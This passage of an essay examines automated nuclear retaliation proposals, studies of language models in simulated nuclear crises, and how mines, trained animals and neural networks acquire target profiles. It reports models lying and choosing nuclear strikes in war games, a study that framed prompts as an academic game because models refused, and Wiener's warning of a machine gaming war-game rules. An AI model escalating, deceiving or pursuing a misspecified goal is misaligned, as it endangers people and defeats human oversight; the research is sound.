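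The United States has also built at least one fail-deadly device. Lowther and McGiffin describe a system on early B-52 bombers that would have detonated the bombs if enemy defences disabled the crew and the aircraft then fell below a set altitude.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin argued in 2019 that presidents have less and less time to decide how to respond to a nuclear attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes and submarine missiles to about 15. Lowther and McGiffin quoted an engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile, flying at five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. A president might then not have time to understand the warning, choose a response and send the order.

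They considered three responses to the short warning time. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, or put its own missiles close enough to Russia and China to give them equally short warning. Each had serious drawbacks, so they suggested a fourth, an AI-based command system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved beforehand, and order the launch. They wrote that it would go well beyond Perimeter because it would determine the response from its own assessment of the attack.

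News coverage was hostile. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) summarised the plan as giving AI control over the launch button. This was a blunt but fair summary of the proposal as it stood.

*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien 2019), a reply by a weapons analyst and army reservist, disputed the premise that new weapons leave a president too little time to respond. Over a long flight, Russia's Avangard hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives a president more warning. The nuclear torpedo Poseidon threatens coastal cities but could not reach Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, the headquarters of the command in charge of American nuclear forces. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast do endanger Washington, but they have done so for decades.

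O'Brien's other main argument was that an automatic system would have to rely on bad information. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the program that mastered the board game Go, though they admitted that a machine could not learn nuclear war through repeated play. O'Brien pointed out that in Go nobody can lie about where the stones are. In a crisis, an enemy will feed false data to sensors, and in a war it will destroy some of them. A system sensitive enough to act on the remaining data might launch by mistake, and one cautious enough not to be misled would have little advantage over people. He preferred cheaper measures, such as mobile command posts, letters of last resort, and equipping the president's aircraft to refuel in flight.

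A 2024 follow-up by the same authors proposed a more detailed design. Soon after taking office, a president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the analysis of warning data and remind the president of the earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would match the incoming attack to the nearest scenario and authorise the response. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic and tell the enemy, avoiding the mistake in *Dr. Strangelove* of keeping such a system secret.

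The manual mode addresses a real weakness. Lowther and McGiffin note that presidents do not take part in the regular command exercises and might have less than ten minutes to make a decision they have never practised. But a president could rehearse without giving any machine the authority to launch.

The main safeguard in the automatic mode is that several algorithms of different design must agree before data passes to the next stage. If they disagree, a person steps in. Using different designs would help against a flaw in any one algorithm, but much less against bad data, because algorithms that receive the same false input, as the American screens did in 1979, may all draw the same wrong conclusion. The proposal also calls for separate types of sensor, which could help correct such errors, as the satellite and radar operators did in 1979.

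The arrangements differ in what sets off retaliation and in who can still prevent it:

| Arrangement | Condition for retaliation | Who decides after that |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn's doomsday machine | Several nuclear explosions on home soil | Nobody |
| Perimeter in the 1980s | Activation, explosions and lost contact | Probably the officers on duty |
| American predelegation | Explosions and lost contact | A senior commander |
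| Proposed American system, automatic mode | Activation and the detection of incoming weapons | Nobody |

The American proposal is the only one of the four that would allow retaliation before an explosion, so it lacks the main advantage that Yarynich saw in Perimeter.

### Language models in simulated crises

Lowther and McGiffin said in 2024 that they opposed using general AI and wanted only specialised programs. Most recent experiments have instead tested large language models, which produce text from patterns learned from huge amounts of writing. Nobody in this debate proposes connecting these models to the missiles, but governments may use them to prepare the assessments and options that leaders see.

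Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced what it intended to do, and could lie. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one without telling the opponent.

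Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once. GPT-5.2 also reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated an already extreme choice. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal, although the games with deadlines also had different storylines.

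Nuclear threats and strikes were poor deterrents. The opponent backed down after only 25% of them, and no model ever made even a small concession. These results come from models playing each other in a game that somebody must win, so they are weak evidence of whether a dead hand would deter a human government.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, reduced the problem to one decision. After nine fixed rounds of rising tension, a model advised a nuclear-armed country against an opponent that could not retaliate. Touchent ran each version 30 times on nine models. In one version, the country was already certain to win without a nuclear strike, yet four models launched in all 30 English runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the model's launch rate from 40% to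 93%.

The set-up encouraged launching. The prompt stated that the models' leaders expected victory and did not mention civilians. It also presented the task as an academic game, because some models refused when asked directly. The high launch rates are therefore less informative than the large shifts caused by a sentence or a change of language, neither of which altered the military situation.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI, is the largest of the three studies. It uses 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis, and varies the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts. Eight models each answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

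In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and actual use made up less than 2% of any model's answers. The rate averaged 31% when the model was advising North Korea and 10% when it was advising the United States. The researchers caution that this difference is not necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

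The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation was to be expected, because the models ran at a setting that leaves some randomness in their answers. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model in a crisis, also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

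Jensen and colleagues found far less nuclear use than Payne did, partly because Payne counted whole games, which gave the models many chances to use nuclear weapons. This cannot explain the whole difference, because a model that used them on 2% of turns, independently each time, would do so in only about 28% of sixteen-turn games. The pressure to win probably explains much of the rest, along with the different models and choices. Neither study compared the models with human experts facing the same scenarios, and developers have since released newer models.

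### Promises and votes on human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. They are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for a 2025 UN General Assembly resolution on AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands that humans keep control and oversight of these systems until countries eliminate the weapons. A committee of the Assembly approved it on November 6 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly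 adopted it on December 1. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) gives the final vote as 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

All the nuclear-armed states opposed the resolution or abstained. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) describes this as unsurprising but considers the resolution a useful basis for further talks. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind governments. The text is also broader than the seven states' promises, because it covers the whole command system, not only the decision to launch, and refers to the elimination of nuclear weapons. A government could object to either point and still intend to keep a person in charge of launching.

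The subject came up again in June 2026 at talks in Geneva on military uses of AI. Most of the discussion was about conventional weapons, but the Arms Control Association (2026) reports that many participants insisted that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

That principle doesn't specify when a human must decide. In the automatic mode that Khalin described for Perimeter, Russia's leaders would still have to activate the system. In Lowther and McGiffin's version, the president would also have chosen the response to each kind of attack, perhaps years earlier. Either government could claim that a human had decided, even if nobody could stop the launch once the sensors had reported an attack.

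## Fixed rules, memory and learning

The mines, torpedoes, automatic guns and retaliation systems that entered service in the twentieth century followed rules that engineers had written. Some of them could still respond differently to the same signal at different times. A sea mine that counts ships may let seven freighters pass and sink the eighth, although all eight make the same noise. Only the mine's count changes as ships pass, and its designers fixed in advance what it would do at every number.

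A learning weapon would go further, because its experience would change the rule itself. This difference is hard to defend in detail, so it helps to set out exactly what a device's output depends on.

### What the output depends on

Suppose a sensor takes one reading at a time. Call the reading x and the output y, which is either "fire" or "wait". In the simplest device, the output depends only on the present reading:

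y = f(x).

Here f is a rule that never changes, as in a plain pressure mine. If the weight on the plate is within the set range, the mine explodes, whatever happened the day before.

A device with memory also has an internal state, s, which might be a count, a timer or a stored measurement. Its transition rule, R, takes the old state and the new reading and produces a new state and an output:

(new s, y) = R(s, x).

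The same reading can now lead to different outputs, because s may have changed. But R stays the same, so anyone who knows R and the current state can work out the effect of the next reading.

In a learning device, experience changes R as well. A further rule, L, revises the transition rule after each reading:

(new s, y) = R(s, x)
new R = L(R, s, x).

To predict the output, someone now needs to know both the R the device left the factory with and what the device has sensed since then.

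These formulas describe whether a rule changes during use, not where it came from. A weapon that was trained on examples but no longer learns therefore fits one of the first two.

### Five readings and three triggers

If a sensor records 3, 6, 4, 7 and 6, a memoryless trigger with a threshold of 5 fires at the second reading, because it is the first above 5.

Now suppose the designers want the device to fire at the third detection instead. They need a memory that can hold 0, 1 or 2, and the whole transition rule fits in a small table:

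| Detections so far | Reading of 5 or less | Reading above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wait, stay at 0 | Wait, go to 1 |
| 1 | Wait, stay at 1 | Wait, go to 2 |
| 2 | Wait, stay at 2 | Fire |

The first 6 raises the count to 1, the 7 raises it to 2, and the last 6, at the fifth reading, fires the device. Only the second 6 fires the device, although the table stays the same throughout.

The third trigger has a threshold that moves. It starts at 5, and the device fires if a reading exceeds it. Each reading that does not fire the device pulls the threshold, T, halfway towards itself:

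new T = (T + x) / 2.

After a reading of 1, the threshold is (5 + 1) / 2 = 3, so a reading of 4 fires the device. After a reading of 4.8, the threshold is 4.9, so a reading of 4 does not fire it.

With the original five readings, the 3 lowers the threshold to 4 and the 6 then fires the device. The memoryless trigger fired at the same point, so an engineer who tested both devices with only this series would think they were identical. A second reading of 4.5 would have shown the difference.

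The moving threshold can also drift far from its starting value. If the sensor records only 1s, the threshold falls from 5 to 3, then 2, then 1.5, and reaches 1.125 after five readings. A reading of 1.2 would then fire the device, although its designers had set it to ignore anything up to 5.

The counting device and the moving threshold each store a single number. The count affects which detection fires the weapon, while the threshold affects what qualifies as a detection. In a weapon with a moving threshold, experience therefore changes the target profile.

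### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

Philosophers of computing drew a similar distinction two decades ago. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, proposed three criteria for deciding whether something is an agent:

- interactivity, meaning that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state;
- autonomy, meaning that it can change its state without a stimulus;
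- adaptability, meaning that it can change the transition rules by which its state changes.

The three criteria were meant to show that software could be a source of good or evil without having a mind. Critics dispute this. The chapter *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, for instance, objects both to the criteria and to treating computer systems as moral agents on that basis. The criteria are still useful for sorting devices, whatever they imply about morality.

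"Autonomy" here means only that something can change without anyone acting on it. A swinging pendulum qualifies, because it keeps changing position with nobody touching it. This is a much less demanding meaning than in the debate about weapons, where autonomy concerns targets and whether a person decides to fire.

The three criteria do not match the three kinds of device one to one. A mine whose count changes only when a ship passes has a memory, but it never changes state without a stimulus. It is autonomous in this sense only if it also has something like a clock. Many American mines of the Second World War had one. *Mine Warfare History and Technology* (Hartmann, 1975), a US Navy laboratory's account, lists delayed arming among their features, along with clocks that turned the mine into a dud after a set time. Neither change required a ship to come near.

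| Device | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure mine | Yes | No | No |
| Ship counter without a clock | Yes | No | No |
| Ship counter with a clock | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moving threshold | Yes | No | Yes |

The last row shows that a device can adapt without being autonomous in this sense. The threshold moves only when a reading arrives.

### Is a landmine merely automatic?

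Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) apply these ideas to weapons in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*. In their account, automatic agents only react to a trigger. An automated agent, such as a homing torpedo, pursues a goal and adjusts its actions according to feedback. Some agents can also plan, and an adapting agent can refine its behaviour as its surroundings change. Taddeo and Blanchard call a system autonomous if it can change its internal states without another agent directly intervening. They add that both rule-based systems and learning systems can meet this condition.

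Some argue that a landmine is merely automatic, not autonomous, because a specific event, such as a footstep, makes it explode. The ICRC and UNODA count mines as autonomous weapons because nobody chooses the target or the moment of the strike. Both sides agree on how a mine works, but they define "autonomous" by different features.

Taddeo and Blanchard's claim is right about a plain pressure mine. Even by their own criteria, though, it fits an American scatterable mine less well, because that mine also tests its own circuits and runs a self-destruct timer, and these changes of state happen without anyone intervening.

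Taddeo and Blanchard could reply that an autonomous weapon must also pursue a goal, and that a timer just runs out. But a Phalanx gun has a goal only in the sense that its designers built it to produce a certain result, and the timer's designers did the same. CAPTOR, a mine that launched a homing torpedo at submarines, is an even harder case for them. The phrase "merely automatic" fits the simplest mines but is a poor description of mines in general.

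Under their definition, an autonomous weapon must be able to change its internal states and "may also" be able to change its transition rules, so it need not be able to learn. Confusing these two abilities can lead to strange conclusions. For example, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, criticise the definition for including an ability to change internal states "and potentially also programming". They conclude that it would be "fundamentally illegal to deploy any system which had such a capability", because nobody could test the system adequately or be sure of its effects.

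That may be a good argument against some weapons that learn in use. But it cannot apply to changes of internal state alone, or it would count against every mine simply for having a clock or a counter. Lundgren and Wood avoid this problem in their own proposal by recommending that a detailed definition of a particular weapon specify both which internal states it can change and whether it can modify its own programming.

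### Mines that count ships

The ship-counting mine is a clear example of memory without learning. Navies used it against minesweepers, which can clear a channel in one pass if every influence mine there explodes at the first imitation of a ship. According to the Navy League, an American association that supports the country's sea services, acoustic mines could be set to explode only after a certain number of ships had passed, which made sweeping harder.

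Suppose a mine is set to explode at the eighth detection. Sweepers cross it six times without setting it off, and the port reopens. The first merchant ship to sail is the seventh detection and passes safely, but the second sets off the mine and sinks.

A navy can make this worse for the sweepers by mixing the settings. In a field of 80 mines with ten at each setting from 1 to 8, six complete passes would set off 60 mines and leave 20. Every pass would have set off ten mines, so the sweepers could not tell from the sixth how many more passes they needed.

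Because of the counter, the enemy and anyone else who uses the channel cannot predict which ship will set off the mine, but the people who set it can if they know how many ships have passed. The counter does not change what the mine registers as a ship. A ferry adds one to the count just as a destroyer does, and either can set off the mine if it is the eighth ship to pass.

Some mines stored information for a shorter time. Hartmann describes American circuits that followed the rise and fall of a ship's signal and could wait for its second peak. To recognise the second peak, a circuit had to keep a record of the first. Its state therefore changed within a single ship's passage, whereas a counter might hold the same number for weeks.

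### A sensor that adjusts itself

The German magnetic mine that the British recovered at Shoeburyness in 1939 is a harder case. It detected ships with a magnetic needle, but the Earth's magnetism differs from place to place, so a needle that balanced in one harbour might not balance in another. According to Hartmann, after the mine had been laid, clockwork adjusted a set of springs until the needle balanced in the local field, and then released the needle.

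The mine had measured the field around it and changed its own setting as a result. Suppose, in invented units, that a mine fires when the field rises 2 above its setting. A mine that set itself to 40 fires at 42, and one that set itself to 45 fires at 47. A field of 43 sets off the first mine but not the second, although both were built the same way.

This adjustment hardly counts as learning. Both mines follow the rule "fire if the field rises by 2", and the adjustment lets them follow it in different places. Later American mines support this reading. They replaced the needle with a coil, which responds only to changes in the field, so they did the same job without storing a local value. The German clockwork implemented the same kind of fixed rule with less convenient parts.

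The moving threshold is different because it keeps changing. The German mine calibrated itself once, before it could fire, and after that a ship of a given magnetism would always produce the same response at the same distance. A sensor that kept rebalancing itself every hour would be closer to the moving threshold. If a large steel ship anchored nearby, the sensor might eventually adjust to the ship's field as part of the background.

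### Neural networks, frozen and updated

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a picture, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and training adjusts them until the network gives good answers to a set of examples. If the makers then freeze the weights and put the network in a weapon, the weapon is trained but does not learn. It will give the same answer to the same picture on the first day and the hundredth, unless the designers have added randomness or a memory.

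The makers may be unable to explain the network's rule in words, because it consists of millions of numbers, but this difficulty does not make the rule change.

Suppose next that a drone records what it sees, and that engineers use the recordings to retrain the network before the next flight. The weights change between missions but stay frozen during each one. Whether this counts as learning depends on the period under discussion, because the drone's experience changes its rule over a year but not during any one attack.

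For a weapon, the more useful period starts at activation, because that is a person's last chance to decide against the attack. If the weapon is updated before activation, the commander launches a trained weapon whose rule somebody could have examined first. The same is true of automatic updates, although the rule is then less likely to have been examined. Test results for last month's version may also be a poor guide to how this month's behaves.

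A weapon whose network updates in use is a learning weapon in the full sense. Two identical drones could leave the same truck at the same time, one to search a forest and the other a town, each adjusting its weights as it flies. An hour later, both might come across the same kind of vehicle, and one might attack while the other flies on. The person who launched them could have known everything about the network at launch and still not have known which drone would attack. In a 2017 report quoted by Taddeo and Blanchard, the UN's disarmament research institute pointed out that a system that keeps learning after deployment is no longer the system its users verified.

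If a hundred drones pool their data in flight, the rule in each one changes mostly because of what the others have encountered. For the commander, the effect is the same as if each drone learned alone, because the rule it applies when it strikes differs from the one it had at activation.

### The objection that learning is only more memory

A sceptic can attack the whole distinction by arguing that the device with the moving threshold also follows a fixed rule. It fires if the reading exceeds the stored number, and otherwise replaces the stored number with the average of the two. That rule is the same a year after the device leaves the factory. Only the threshold changes, and it is part of the internal state, like the count in the mine.

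The same move works for any learning program. Take a device whose transition rule R changes according to L. Put R itself into the memory, so that the enlarged state is

S = (s, R).

Now define a new rule, U, which uses the R in memory to produce the output and then uses L to revise it:

(new S, y) = U(S, x).

U never changes. If the program can also revise L, L becomes part of the memory too, and the same argument applies. A network that updates its weights in flight still updates them with one fixed program. On this view, a learning weapon differs from a ship-counting mine only in having much more memory.

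Some philosophers who use the distinction nearly concede this. Taddeo and Blanchard count a network's weights as part of its internal state. On their account, a network that revises its weights is changing its state, and it is unclear what its transition rule would then be. Lundgren and Wood write that machines only ever execute processes, and that in this sense all machines are automatic.

As mathematics, the objection is correct. There are two replies, and neither of them denies it.

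### The level of description

Floridi and Sanders accept that whether a device is adaptable depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features that an observer takes into account. One of their examples is Menace, a machine made of matchboxes that the British researcher Donald Michie described in 1961.

Menace plays noughts and crosses using 304 matchboxes, one for each position it can face. Each box contains coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. The operator finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and makes that move. After a loss, the operator removes the beads that led to it. After a draw, the operator puts each played bead back in its box with one more of the same colour, and after a win with three more. The beads for bad moves gradually disappear, and after enough games Menace stops losing.

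The machine can be accurately described in three ways, depending on how much an observer sees. Someone who watches a single game sees it make moves partly at random, with no sign of learning. Over a whole tournament, the same observer would see it improve and conclude that its rule was changing. An observer who could look into the boxes and read the operator's instructions would see one fixed procedure for drawing, adding and removing beads.

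This reply explains why people disagree, but it has the awkward implication that a mine could stop being adaptable without anybody touching it. A minesweeping crew that knows nothing about the counter might reasonably say that the mine's rule changed at the eighth ship. If adaptability depends on what the observer can see, giving the crew a wiring diagram would turn the adaptable mine into a fixed one.

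Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, make a related argument against Floridi and Sanders by separating the user's view from the designer's. They picture an artificial agent as controlled by a table, much like the one for the third detection above. If the program cannot modify its table, the designer can see that it cannot, however lively the agent looks to its user, and is fully responsible for the agent's behaviour. They argue that the designer remains strongly responsible even if the program can modify the whole table.

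So the level of description needs a justification. For weapons, the obvious choice is the target profile, because the person who activates a weapon has to judge what it may strike. The counter does not change the rule at that level, because the mine responds to the same ships before and after the count. The moving threshold does change it, because "ignores anything up to 5" was true at activation and could be false an hour later. The averaging formula stayed the same throughout, but knowing that does not help a commander judge what the weapon may strike.

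The sceptic could also reply that the counting mine's profile changes from "no ship" to "any ship" at the eighth detection. The formulas allow that description, so the level alone is not enough to settle every case.

### Whether testers can list what the device might do

The other reply is about how much of the change people can foresee, whatever the change is called. Even if the third-detection device is called adaptable, its table has only six entries, so testers can write down everything it will ever do and try each entry on a bench in a few minutes.

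The moving threshold has many more possible states. If a computer stores the threshold in 16 bits, it can take 65,536 values. Nobody has to test them one by one, because two facts hold for every possible history. The threshold can never rise, since only a reading at or below it can move it, and it can't fall below the lowest reading so far. Together they guarantee that the device will always fire at a reading above 5.

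A small neural network with a million weights of 16 bits each has so many possible settings that their number is about 4.8 million digits long. Training during use would reach only a tiny fraction of these settings, but there is usually no short way to work out which ones, or to show that they are all safe. The sceptic's rule U is still fixed, but knowing it isn't enough for the testers to predict what the weapon will attack.

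The difference between memory and learning is therefore partly one of size and structure, and a fixed rule does not always have the advantage. A frozen network can also have too many possible inputs to list. The number of possible pictures of 100 by 100 dots in 256 shades of grey has about 24,000 digits, so testers can show the network only a few of them. Testing a frozen network on ten thousand well-chosen pictures still samples the rule that the weapon will use, whereas a network that updates in flight may no longer have the tested rule by the time the weapon strikes.

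A large enough memory can cause the same difficulty without any change to the weights. A language model with frozen weights can pick up a new task from a few examples in the text it is given, which is part of its internal state. A weapon that used such a model and kept a long record of its mission would still be classed as a fixed-rule or trained weapon, but its users might find its behavior as hard to predict as that of a weapon that learned.

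Designers can also make a learning device more predictable by limiting what it can learn. Suppose they add a line of code that stops the moving threshold from falling below 3. Testers can then promise that the device will ignore every reading up to 3 and fire at every reading above 5, whatever it has experienced. Its history affects only how it responds to readings in between. This limit is easy to write because the device learns a single number with a known meaning. A network that recognises vehicles has no single weight that means "bus", so there is no obvious place to set a similar limit.

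## Weapons that were trained, from pigeons to neural networks

Engineers can give a weapon a target profile by showing it examples of targets and correcting its mistakes until it responds as they want, instead of writing the profile down. The first weapons of this kind relied on animals because no machine of the time could recognise a ship by its shape.

In *Pigeons in a Pelican* (1960), the American psychologist B. F. Skinner repeats a story from the First World War that illustrates the method. British submarines released food as they crossed the English Channel, and gulls learned to follow them. People on shore could then find German submarines by looking for flocks of gulls. The gulls followed both navies' submarines because the food had taught them to recognise the type of vessel.

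### Skinner's pigeon-guided bomb

Skinner began his own project at the University of Minnesota in 1940. He wanted a homing device for missiles that would shoot down aircraft, but as the war went on the plan changed to bombs aimed at ships and ground targets. In his first test, a harnessed pigeon rode a motorised hoist across a room towards a bull's-eye with grain at its centre. The bird steered the hoist up, down or sideways by moving its head, and it learned to reach the grain from any starting position.

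Government scientists turned the idea down twice. The food company General Mills then took it up as a public service, and in June 1943 the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran much of America's weapons research, gave the company a modest contract.

By then the birds were pecking at images of the target area projected onto a screen, and they earned a few grains for pecking at the target. In the training boxes, two beams of light crossed at the correct point, so a peck there interrupted both and registered as a hit. The grain came after an unpredictable number of pecks, which made the birds persistent enough to keep pecking without reward for longer than a bomb could take to fall.

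Skinner's team taught pigeons to follow various targets on land and at sea, to ignore large patches that stood for clouds or anti-aircraft fire, and to stay with one target while another was in view. One bird kept the apparatus pointing at one street intersection on an aerial map for five minutes, although pausing for a second or two would have lost the target.

The bomb was a winged glider called the Pelican. It was to turn pecks into steering by air pressure:

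1. A lens in the nose projected the view ahead onto a plate, and the pigeon pecked at the target's image.
2. Each peck briefly opened four air valves at the edges of the plate.
3. If the image was in the centre, all four valves let in the same amount of air and the glider held its course.
4. If the image had moved by even a quarter of an inch, the valves on one side let in more air. The difference in pressure moved a diaphragm, which sent a correction to the controls.

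This is feedback control, as in the FIDO torpedo. But the torpedo could only compare how loud a noise was on each side, while the pigeon could pick out a shape it had learned.

The Pelican had room for three pigeons, each with its own lens and plate, and the controls followed the majority. If each bird were off target 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least two would be off target at once 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). Voting would not correct a mistake that all three had learned from the same training pictures.

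Skinner's team later worked out a system in which three pigeons would guide a bomb falling towards two ships. If one bird pecked at a different ship from the other two, the apparatus punished it, and it switched to their ship at once. The punishment would have changed the bird's response to the same view while the bomb was falling, so this design came close to a weapon that learns during use.

By December 1943, a team of three pigeons could make a simulator follow a target around a room. No pigeon ever steered a real bomb, and Skinner's article gives no hit rate.

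The government office refused to extend the contract in January 1944. Skinner appealed with new data, but a specialist in control systems calculated that the pigeons' signal would make the bomb swing wildly and lose its target. Skinner then brought a live pigeon to a hearing before a committee of leading scientists. It pecked steadily at the projected target even with its box open and the scientists peering in, and they struggled not to laugh. Officials wrote in the refusal that the project would "seriously delay others" with more immediate promise in combat.

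Skinner thought the physicists could not believe that anyone could reliably control a pigeon's behaviour. He had a stake in the project, though, and there were also engineering reasons for doubt. His team had received only rough specifications for the Pelican, and no homing device had yet managed to steer it, so a system that worked in the simulator might still fail in flight.

The Naval Research Laboratory revived the idea after the war. In simulated attacks, a single pigeon tracked well but occasionally lost the target. Birds left over from the wartime project still struck the right target after six years without practice. Pigeons can always keep learning, but what these birds had learned was stable enough to treat as frozen while a bomb fell.

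### The Soviet anti-tank dogs

The Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under enemy tanks. The dogs became an official part of the army in 1935, according to Learning History's *Soviet Anti Tank Dogs*, a page on a popular history website. Each dog wore a pouch with a lever that pulled out a safety pin when the dog dived under a tank, setting off the charge. The lever was a fixed trigger, like a mine's, and would have worked just as well under a lorry, so the choice of target depended on the dog's training.

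The best evidence about the programme is a Soviet report from July 1941, which the blog Tank Archives published in translation as *Let Slip the Dogs of War* (2014). In trials in 1939 and 1940, a dog destroyed an obsolete MS-1 tank moving in second gear. In all the other trials, the dogs carried dummy pouches and dived under a moving tank every time. The engineer who wrote the report recommended the method, and a factory had already made 3,000 pouches. But the report does not describe any dogs in battle.

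According to a well-known story, the dogs failed in battle because they had been trained with Soviet diesel tanks. German tanks ran on petrol, so the dogs supposedly followed the familiar smell back to their own side. Tank Archives argues that the report disproves this, since the MS-1 had a petrol engine and using the newest diesel tanks to train dogs would have been wasteful. However, the report names the tank in only one trial, so it does not establish what trainers used elsewhere. Training with petrol engines would not have solved the problem, because most Soviet tanks in 1941 were older models that also ran on petrol.

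Some dogs may well have run towards Soviet tanks, but the diesel explanation has little support. In 1960, Skinner mentioned the Soviet dogs only as a story that was circulating.

Learning History describes a different failure. Because fuel was short, trainers had shown a later group of dogs only stationary, silent tanks. At the front, most of these dogs refused to approach moving tanks, and the more persistent ran alongside them. The website is not a strong source, but its account is compatible with the earlier trials, in which the tanks moved and the dogs dived under them. In both stories, the dogs had learned to recognise something about the training tanks that their targets lacked.

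### Wiener, Samuel and the learning machine

In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play checkers. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter. He did not specify how much weight each feature deserved, or even whether it was good or bad. After 8 or 10 hours of play, the program played better than he did.

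The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) took this program as a warning. His article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* that May, predicted that learning machines might one day control the button in a nuclear war. He thought machines that did not learn were probably already used for this purpose.

Wiener pointed out that a learning machine could not train on real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably be gone before the machine had enough experience. Its designers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might find a strategy that won "a nominal victory on points" but destroyed the country.

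Wiener also thought that people would have trouble noticing such a mistake in time. When a machine works out its own strategy, its designers no longer understand many of the steps it takes to reach its conclusions, and it may act faster than they can follow. Even if they can turn it off, they might not know that they should until it is too late.

Samuel replied in *Science* in September. According to the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except when it malfunctions. He held that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer specified.

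Samuel was right that his program had no will of its own, but Wiener's argument requires only a machine that pursues its programmers' goal by means they did not foresee. Samuel's program also shows how little programmers may have to "put in". He supplied the learning procedure and the list of features, but the program beat him with weights it had learned through its own play.

Twenty years later Samuel had not changed his mind. In a draft review of an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later warnings an "almost paranoid obsession" and the fears behind them largely unjustified. No learning machine had started a war by then, but that is weak evidence against Wiener's argument about war games, because no country is known to have given such a machine control of its missiles.

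### How training produces a target profile

Samuel chose the features for his program, and the program learned their weights. A neural network that recognises vehicles usually starts with just the brightness and colour of each pixel, so training has to produce the features as well as the weights.

People first label a large number of pictures, for example by drawing boxes around the vehicles in drone footage and naming each type. The network gives each picture a score, p, between 0 and 1, for how strongly it matches "tank". A formula called the loss measures how wrong the score is:

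loss = −log p if the label is "tank"
loss = −log (1 − p) if it is not.

For a picture of a tank, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The training program calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this over the whole collection of pictures, usually many times.

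An invented example with only two weights shows where the target profile comes from. Suppose a program notes whether a picture contains a long gun barrel (x₁ = 1 if it does, 0 if not) and whether it contains mud (x₂ = 1 or 0). It calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

and treats the picture as a tank if p is above 0.6. After each picture, each weight changes by (label − p) × x, where the label is 1 for a tank and 0 for anything else.

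Both weights start at 0. The first picture, a tank in mud, scores 0.5, so each weight rises by 0.5. A second tank in mud scores 0.73 and raises both weights to about 0.77. The program now accepts muddy tanks, but it also accepts a muddy tractor, which scores 0.68, because mud has the same weight as a gun barrel.

Now someone adds a picture of a muddy tractor, labeled 0. The weight for mud falls to about 0.09, and the weight for the barrel doesn't change. The tractor's score drops to 0.52, while a tank on a dry road still scores 0.68.

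The rule about mud came from the choice of pictures, and nobody wrote it. A test would not have exposed it if all the tanks in the test, and nothing else, stood in mud. The Soviet dogs supposedly made the same kind of mistake.

In this example, anyone can read the target profile from the two weights, because people decided in advance what x₁ and x₂ stood for. A real network passes its numbers through many layers, each combining the results of the previous one, and nobody assigns meanings to the intermediate results. One part of a network might respond to both tank tracks and ploughed furrows, and its effect on the final score would depend on many other parts.

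An engineer can describe a pressure mine's trigger with one number, the force that sets it off. For a neural network, engineers can measure the score it gives any picture they choose, and they can cover parts of the picture to find out which ones affected the score. These tests are useful, but they describe the network's response to particular pictures and do not give a boundary that holds for all pictures.

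### The Kargu-2 in Libya

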